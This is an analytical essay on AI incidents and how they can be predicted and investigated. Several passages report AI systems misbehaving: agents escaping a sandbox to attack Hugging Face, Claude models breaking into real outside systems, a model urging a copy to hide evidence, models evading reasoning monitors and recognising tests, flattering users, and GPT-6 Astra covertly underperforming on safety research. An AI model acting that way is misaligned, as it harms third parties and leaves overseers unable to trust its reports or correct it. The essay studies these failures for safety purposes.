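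In *Downwind of the Labs*, Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, focuses more on who was harmed, comparing the incident to a chemical leak that drifts over a town (Mogull, 2026). Customers affected by a cloud outage have at least chosen the service and signed a contract, but Hugging Face had never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. Perrow also gave most weight to such bystanders. Mogull's comparison is the best argument for outside regulation, but it explains little about the cause. Gas drifts with the wind, whereas the agents went to Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might hold material about their test. On the internet, there is also no equivalent of building a chemical plant far from any town.

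In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), published in Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick argued that OpenAI flattered itself by presenting its models as so capable that they had fought their way out. This account, she wrote, served as advertising and distracted from ordinary negligence. She wants mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing practices, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) similarly argues that the word "rogue" attracts attention but hides the details that engineers need.

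Klonick was writing eight days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and her claim that someone had "left the door open" is not quite right. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI says it had tested. But the August report contains better evidence for her view than she had in July. OpenAI had given many separate jobs the same login, left its monitors off, and restarted the tests after agents had already escaped. Whether this was legally negligent is for others to decide, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Of these readings, hers best explains the events of July, but it explains less well why competent staff could look at the message board in June and think it was safe to continue.

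### Anthropic's open connections

Klonick's open door describes what happened at Anthropic more accurately. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups them into three incidents. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

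In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In another incident, Claude published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the last incident, a newer model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

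These cases were much closer to an ordinary lapse than to a system accident. Claude did not need an undiscovered flaw to get out in any of them, and checking the connection before each test would have prevented them all. They also involved some unlucky combinations, such as the shared name and a target that Claude could not reach. The false statement in the instructions that there was no internet also mattered, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real computers as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.

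Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later it acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

The way Anthropic found these cases gives some support to FAI's hope that institutions will learn from accidents. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

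## How far can an AI model's failures be predicted?

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so they failed in a similar way. Many AI failures are more erratic. A model may get a task right and then fail at it a minute later. Such errors are harder for engineers to guard against than consistent ones because testing may not reveal them.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The total error is the square of the bias plus the variance, and the share that comes from variance is the error incoherence:

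error incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. One model always answers 110. Its average is off by 10, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 0, and its error incoherence is 0. Another model answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but each answer is 10 away from the average, so its variance is 100 and its error incoherence is 1. Both models have a mean squared error of 100, but after seeing a few answers from each, an observer can predict the first model's next answer and can't predict whether the second's will be too high or too low.

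The researchers tested models from mid-2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of Chinese open models in several sizes. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs for an agent to repair, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. In most tests, each model tried each question at least 30 times.

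The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This pattern also held among attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by hard questions taking longer and producing more scattered mistakes. The longer half of the attempts was much more erratic than the shorter half, although about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, made its errors slightly more consistent, except with Sonnet 4. Length itself therefore probably doesn't cause the inconsistency, and an unusually long attempt may just be a sign that the model has lost track of the problem.

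Model size had no uniform effect on how consistent errors were. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent, though that trend was noisy. With Google's Gemma 3 models, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. Small models were also trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these models got larger, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

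Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures "may look more like industrial accidents" than like a model steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the core melts. In Perrow's terms this would be a component failure, although erratic components also make system accidents more likely.

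Averaging several answers reduces erratic error. When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is useful for quiz questions but much less useful for agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be averaged.

### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that error incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0, which makes it perfectly coherent by this measure.

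The measure is even stranger on a pass-or-fail task, where a model scores as more incoherent the less often it fails. If the model fails a share q of its attempts, the squared bias is q² and the variance is q(1 − q), which add up to q. The error incoherence is the variance divided by this total, or 1 − q. A model that fails one attempt in a hundred therefore scores 0.99, while one that fails nine in ten scores 0.1.

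Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this. They now use the narrower term "error incoherence" and stress that it describes what a model's errors look like, not how many it makes. The objection doesn't undermine their comparison of long and short attempts, because the two groups had similar scores and differed in how scattered their failures were. The comparison also addresses the criticism that harder tasks would obviously produce more random slips.

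The inference about future accidents is harder to defend. A model with a hidden goal could still answer science questions as well as it was able to, and its mistakes would look as random as any other model's. If it competently pursued the wrong goal, its misbehaviour would be consistent and would appear as bias, but only in tests where the goal made a difference. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they need tasks with a known right answer, which limits what they can measure about hidden goals. The experiment with the mathematical bowl doesn't help much either, because its training data contained only one target and the models had no chance to learn a wrong one.

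Another critic thought that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up a fact that was one step away, or have everything it needs and weigh it badly. To separate these causes, the critic proposed repeating the important information just before the agent decides, to see which failures disappear, and then giving the agent an easy way to ask for more information. Any failures that remain would probably be due to bad judgement. The critic expects lost information to explain most of the erratic failures in long runs. Researchers should run this experiment because the causes need different remedies, and reminders would only help an agent that loses track of what it has read.

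The Hugging Face break-in fits the forecast poorly. Hundreds of agents with impossible tasks turned to the same kind of cheating and cooperated on it for days, which is closer to bias than to variance. But Hägele and colleagues had allowed for this case. They believe the training goals behind their own test tasks were sound, and they warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded break-ins. Training can also produce consistent misbehaviour less directly, as in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to misbehave much more widely.

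It is fairly well established that models from mid-2025 made more erratic errors on long tasks. This is weak evidence about the accidents that much more capable models might cause, especially since developers may reward some of the wrong behaviour without noticing.

### Failures that have not happened yet

A model's failures can be individually unpredictable and still occur at a steady rate, just as a single coin toss is unpredictable but about half of 1,000 tosses will be heads. If a model fails on average once in 20 attempts, a few hundred trials will give a good estimate of that rate. The rate of a failure that testers have never seen is much harder to estimate.

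Suppose the failure has a chance p of happening on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, we look for the p at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. After 300 operations without a death, the true risk could still be as high as 1 percent.

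An AI model that passes every case in a test may still fail in rare cases. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. The improvement is far too large to be chance. But if a test like this had 300 cases, a result of 0 percent would be compatible with a true rate of 1 percent, or 10,000 violations in a million such tasks.

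The most dangerous failures must be so rare that testing can't practically confirm it. Regulators require an aircraft system to average a billion hours between such failures. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets this standard takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running side by side, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. They also considered whether engineers could meet this requirement by finding and fixing faults one at a time.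 For one experimental program, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to cause a failure.

They found one exception, for systems that rarely make decisions. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. But if a system made only one decision a month, and each trial took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure at the required rate within 16 days.

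Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer who starts from complete ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000 hours and about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million. To be confident of a million hours after testing for only 1,000, an observer must therefore have been nearly convinced before the test began.

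An observer might believe a new system is reliable because similar products have a good record, but such a record justifies only limited confidence. If a company's methods have succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance that they fail the next time is still one in twelve by Laplace's rule of succession. Bridge engineers can add a safety margin and test with heavier loads than the bridge will ever carry. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this seldom works for software, because software fails on particular combinations of events and usually has no single kind of stress that testers can increase. Perrow gives a similar reason for thinking that nobody can list accidents beforehand.

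AI models are easier to test than aircraft in that developers can run thousands of copies at once and replay past tasks. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. By the rule of three, any type of misbehaviour that never appeared in that many independent tasks would be unlikely to occur more than once in 18,000 tasks. This would be quite reassuring for most office work, but it would not be enough for an agent that could do irreversible damage and carried out a million tasks a day.

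Extra computing power improves testing only if the tests resemble real use and somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that computers had become fast enough to simulate very extensive tests, so the doubt had partly shifted to whether engineers could trust the equipment that ran and judged them. The scorer that OpenAI used for ExploitGym, for example, never checked how an agent had got its answer. Each new model also differs from the last in ways that nobody fully understands, so a clean record for the old one is only weak evidence about the new one, a problem that airliners mostly avoid because they change slowly.

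### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three doesn't account for how close a model came to failing during a clean test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to forecast failures. For each prompt in a test, they estimated the elicitation probability, which is how often the model would do the bad thing if somebody sent that prompt many times. If a prompt produces dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries, the model would almost certainly pass an ordinary test of it, but the elicitation probability still shows that the model can fail.

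Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that if p is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt, −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit this curve to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extended it to a large deployment.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives 5.2 for 10,000 prompts, or about 1 in 180, and 3.9 for 100,000 prompts, or about 1 in 50. A developer who had never seen the model fail could therefore expect somebody to eventually find a prompt that produces the behaviour one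 time in 50.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models, they made forecasts from a small part of each set and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, including tests with only 100 prompts, they came that close 72 percent of the time. Their method was also less likely to underestimate the risk, an error that gives developers false confidence. It did so 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

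A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten is imprecise, but it is far more useful than knowing only that nothing has gone wrong yet. Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly forecast 75 percent of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also did well at forecasting when a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, although only on multiple-choice questions.

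Small risks can also add up across many prompts, even when no single prompt is especially risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts come from the same source as prompts in real use. A developer can come close to this by sampling past conversations, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail, and customers give new models new kinds of work. The researchers also forecast failures for at most 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested, whereas a popular model answers billions. They think the same curve would fit much larger numbers of prompts, and it may, but checking this directly would be too expensive.

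The method also requires someone to name a behaviour before it can be forecast. It is good at predicting whether a known kind of failure will occur, but poor at predicting which unknown kind will. Nobody at OpenAI would have asked how likely agents were to break into Hugging Face to study a scoring program, but they could have asked how often an agent leaves its sandbox. A broad question like that covers many accidents that nobody has imagined.

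### Models that recognise tests

These estimates all depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had told its testers it suspected it was being tested. It made such comments in about 13 percent of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe but called the behaviour an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

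Newer models have made more such comments. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, so counting comments is a crude way to measure how often a model recognises a test. The count can also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The newsletter Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it wrote down less of its reasoning overall. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests did not provide "substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

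A failure estimate based on tests is weaker if the model often recognises them and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 13 percent of them, the other 2,610 still give an upper bound of about 1.1 failures per 1,000, compared with 1 per 1,000 if all the tests counted. If it recognises 90 percent, only 300 tests are informative, and the bound rises to 10 per 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

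Even the 13 percent case may be worse than this arithmetic suggests. Models most easily recognise strange and extreme scenarios as tests, and testers invent such scenarios to provoke rare behaviour. The tests that models don't recognise may be too ordinary to provoke it. However, a model that comments on being tested might have behaved just as well if it hadn't suspected a test.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should take the model's awareness of tests into account. The card also tracks cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do deliberately poor work in tests, the model could evade the monitors that read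 its reasoning.

OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) therefore wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Good results alone can't show whether a model is safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour.

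That argument is reasonable here only because there was already some evidence of concealment. Without such evidence, it might be unfair to developers, since both good and bad results could count against them. METR's answer is that outside evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems and can't rely on a test just before release. A model is less likely to treat records of real work as a test, which is a good reason to replay ordinary tasks, as OpenAI did, and to monitor models after release. In OpenAI's replay, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is better evidence than a clean result in an obviously artificial scenario, although a monitor can miss misbehaviour.

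In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Waymo's average and its surprises

Waymo can measure the safety of its robotaxis on real roads, which avoids the problem of artificial tests. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An estimate based on so many miles is a good guide to how often the cars will injure people in similar conditions.

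On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

The two facts are compatible. The crash statistics count injuries, so they do not include a car that drives into a closed road without hitting anyone. Rare conditions also have little effect on an average. Suppose that one in 10,000 of Waymo's miles, or 27,000 miles, were near a freeway closure. If its cars made a serious mistake once every 1,000 of those miles, they would make 27 such mistakes, or one per 10 million miles of driving overall. The average would look excellent, although the cars would be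 quite unsafe near closures. These figures are invented, but any average over mostly ordinary driving can look good despite a weakness of this kind.

For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on a city street, the average is the right number to use. A regulator also has to consider whether many cars will fail together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, and an average for individual cars helps little with that. Several cars drove into the closure, so their software probably had a consistent error that they all shared. A realistic test of that situation might well have exposed the error, if someone had thought to include one.

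## Can the cause of an AI failure be found?

Aviation became safe largely because people learned from crashes, including many that nobody had predicted. This worked because investigators could usually find out what had gone wrong. If nobody can explain an AI failure even after it happens, AI companies can't learn this way.

### The case for pessimism

The argument that the search is hopeless has three premises:

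1. An AI failure needs many conditions at once, so none of them is the cause.
2. A model learns its behaviour in training, so there is no faulty line of code to find.
3. The evidence is far too large for people to read.

Cook had hospitals in mind when he argued that accidents result from several conditions acting together, and he was largely right. This means that an accident has no single cause, but investigators may still be able to find the several causes. At Three Mile Island they found all four failures, and the dispute afterwards was mostly about which to blame.

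If investigators can repeat a failure, its causes are easier to find when it needed several conditions together. If it needed four, removing any one prevents it, so four experiments are enough to confirm them all. The causes are much harder to find when either of two conditions would have been enough alone. Removing one then changes nothing, so an investigator who tests them one at a time will wrongly rule out both.

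Learned behaviour and the amount of evidence are more serious obstacles. After Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work for similar cases. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Reviewing them at one minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. Automatic searches are not perfect, and an earlier, smaller one had missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. But they make the amount of evidence a much smaller problem than it would be for human readers.

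People who ask why an AI failed may want to know which step of a run went wrong, why the model took that step, or what in its training made such a step likely. Each of these questions is usually harder to answer than the one before.

### Finding the step

When a team of agents fails at a task, its developers usually read the record to find the mistake. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this instead. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 records of failed tasks from 127 teams of agents. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the records come from teams that an algorithm put together, and 58 from one team that engineers designed by hand.

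Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. If a record has several decisive mistakes, they count only the earliest. For example, a team of agents might have to find the population of a town. One agent opens a page about a different town with the same name, and a second agent, assigned to check the result, approves it. Correcting either mistake would have led to the right answer. The first agent is responsible under this rule because its mistake came earlier, although someone repairing the team might sensibly start with the checker.

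Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the records, a little under half an hour on each. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first labels and settled these by discussion. The researchers then gave language models the same job. Some models read the whole record at once, some went through it step by step until they noticed a mistake, and some repeatedly chose the half of the record they thought contained the mistake. At best, they named the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the decisive step 14.2 percent of the time. On the much longer records from the team designed by hand, they named the step less than 9 percent of the time at best.

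Failures are especially hard to trace in long records. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that the best methods found the right step in about 15 percent of records with ten steps, but in almost none with close to 100. Their method first draws a graph of which steps depended on which, then examines the steps around the most likely mistake. It improved accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27 percent over the best earlier methods.

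The highest scores of 2026 are much better, but they probably come from a test on only 21 records, since every score in it is a multiple of one twenty-first. In that test, from *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), GPT-5 alone named the right agent in 38.1 percent of records and the right step in 28.6 percent. The best combination of methods reached 76.2 and 61.9 percent. On a different set of records, GPT-5 alone named the right agent 51 percent of the time but the right step only 5.2 percent.

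A failure may not always have one correct step to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 records and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, a given colleague also marked it slightly less than half the time. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas about how the agents should do the task. For example, if agents could either search the web or write code, an expert who expected a web search might consider writing code a mistake, while a colleague might consider it reasonable.

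The study attributes the low scores on Who&When largely to the requirement to give a single answer. The researchers asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and scored how well this ranking matched the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. The best single model scored 0.44 on records from the team designed by hand, where random guessing scored 0.13. It scored 0.79 on the shorter records from automatically generated teams, where random guessing scored 0.31. Combining models from different companies worked better than asking one model repeatedly.

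These results show that models can help, but disagreement among experts probably doesn't explain most of the earlier failure. Zhang's experts were sure of at least 70 percent of their first labels, so a method that matched only those labels would have scored at least 70 percent instead of 14. The experts in the later study also worked without guidance on what counted as a good strategy, so some may have been stricter than others. Several answers are not much of a problem for a developer, who can start with the steps that everyone marked, as In and colleagues suggest.

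A better way to settle such disagreements is to correct a step, run the team again and see whether it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive mistake as one whose correction would turn failure into success, but their experts identified it by reading, not by rerunning the team. Wang and colleagues used a language model to predict how the corrected run would go. Another method, AgenTracer, was trained using replayed runs.

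### Running the failure again

After the Comet crashes of 1954, investigators pressurised another Comet in a water tank until it burst. They could not return the lost aircraft to the moment before it broke up. Investigators of an AI failure can come close to doing this, because the developer still has the model and the record of the run contains most of the model's input. They can cut the record off just before a harmful step and have the model continue from there many times, with or without a change.

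In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. The model reached the real internet within about 30 actions and went on for more than 1,800, repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements as accurate and reported that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

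The experiments gave Anthropic good reason to change its mind. When investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real after only 1 percent of its actions. Investigators then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns, as often as before.

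More direct statements did work. When investigators added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder not to touch systems outside the task stopped it 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on with a plan because it has already started.

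Claude Opus 4.7, which had broken into a real company's website, responded quite differently. Its response depended on whether it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already written that it was.

| Change to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 still used or attacked the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
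| A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

After the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages or data. None of the original instructions said which systems Claude was allowed to attack. The experiments showed that this omission contributed to the failure for Opus 4.7, which reading alone could not have established, and testers can easily correct it.

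Reruns can also show that an outcome was lucky. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which looked like good judgement. When investigators replayed that moment, the model stopped only about 5 percent of the time. Crash investigators can't rerun a crash, so they see only one outcome and can't tell how typical it was.

If a failure is erratic, testing a suspected cause takes many reruns. Suppose a model fails in 5 percent of its attempts, and investigators remove one condition and see no failures in 20 reruns. There was a 36 percent chance of that result even if the condition had nothing to do with the failure. They would need 59 reruns without a failure to bring this chance below 5 percent. This is practical for most agents, but some of the Claude runs lasted more than a day.

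The method has other weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside world, and may have done so poorly. The record also still contains the earlier misbehaviour, which may encourage more. Asking the model to explain itself is even less reliable. Mythos 5 admitted the possibility of real harm 27 percent of the time when investigators described the question as a private note, but only 13 percent otherwise.

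Anthropic also looked inside the models with two tools. One turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English, and the other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The results were weak evidence that Mythos 5 was sometimes less certain than its writing implied. But the first tool's paragraphs can contain fabrications, and Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning more because researchers have more experience interpreting it. Inspecting the internals is therefore a promising addition to the other methods, but it is far less informative than examining a cracked piece of metal.

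It matters whether a model misbehaved deliberately or by mistake. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a simple filter may be enough to stop a mistake, but a model that means to get around its restrictions will also get around the filter. The post adds that alarming behaviour in past studies has mostly turned out to have a harmless explanation. *Model Incrimination* proposes reading a model's reasoning for possible motives, then changing its surroundings to test them. The researchers built six situations for practising this. Nobody knows for certain why a model acted, so they can't check their conclusions directly and instead look for independent experiments that agree. In the Mythos 5 case, for example, Anthropic's experiments suggested that an honest mistake was unlikely to be the whole explanation, but found no evidence that the model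 was knowingly lying.

### From behaviour to training

AI failures are easiest to explain when training did not cause them. In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers raised the share to 16 percent in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip. It could make the model drop the most probable next word.

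All three causes were specific and fixable, but finding them took weeks. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different machines. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's usual tests had not shown the decline, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Because a model's answers vary even without a bug, the effects of a bug are easy to mistake for normal variation.

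An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter its users. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, stress that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company had made several changes to its training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the flattery when combined, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described. OpenAI knew when the behaviour had started and still had the previous version, so it could reverse the update within days without being certain of the cause.

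In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. To the researchers' surprise, the model began to praise tyrants and give harmful advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. Another copy, trained on similar code that users had requested for a computer security class, did not do this. The behavior therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

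Later that year, OpenAI researchers partly explained the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest when the model processed the words of morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on bad code seems to have strengthened a character the model had already learned from earlier training text. This is some of the best evidence that learned behaviour can be explained. But the researchers already knew which training data had caused the misbehaviour, because they had added that data themselves.

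Investigators of a finished commercial model have no such head start. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training records to find out why the model's reasoning about its surroundings was so biased. In about 0.025 percent of training episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes involved using a computer, and some of the tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. The websites in these episodes were simulated, so training may have made the model too ready to assume that it was in a simulation everywhere. However, the behaviour became less common during training, so Anthropic doubts that training directly rewarded it.

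Comparing two versions of the model was more informative. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up, and another without them. It released the second because employees found it more usable. The investigators later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this version averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

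Even so, it "could not identify a single root cause", but its list of contributing factors is still useful. The list includes the open internet connection, the missing limits in the instructions, momentum, and too little training in when to stop. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. But biased reasoning had already declined in the newer models before Anthropic began to track it closely, and nobody can be sure what caused the decline or what might reverse it.

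The most direct way to test whether some training data caused a behaviour is an ablation, which means training the model again without that data. This is very expensive for a large model, and more so if either of two sets of data could cause the behaviour alone, because removing only one wouldn't stop it. If a developer suspects 50 sets of training tasks, removing them one at a time takes 50 training runs, but removing every possible pair takes 1,225. Restarting from a midway copy, as Anthropic did, is cheaper but can't show the effect of anything the model learned before that point. Investigators can also add a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour appears. The model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, whereas none of eight ordinary Claude models did.

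OpenAI has had less success explaining a more recent problem. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, but about 10 percent when it presented the work as safety research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI found that the drop went along with ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but it did not find the exact cause.

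OpenAI still knows a good deal about the failure. It can measure the gap, has an older model without one, and knows which stage of training to search. Users noticed the flattery of 2025 within days, but this failure was harder to notice because a model that does slightly worse work looks much like one that finds the work difficult. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

### What an investigation needs

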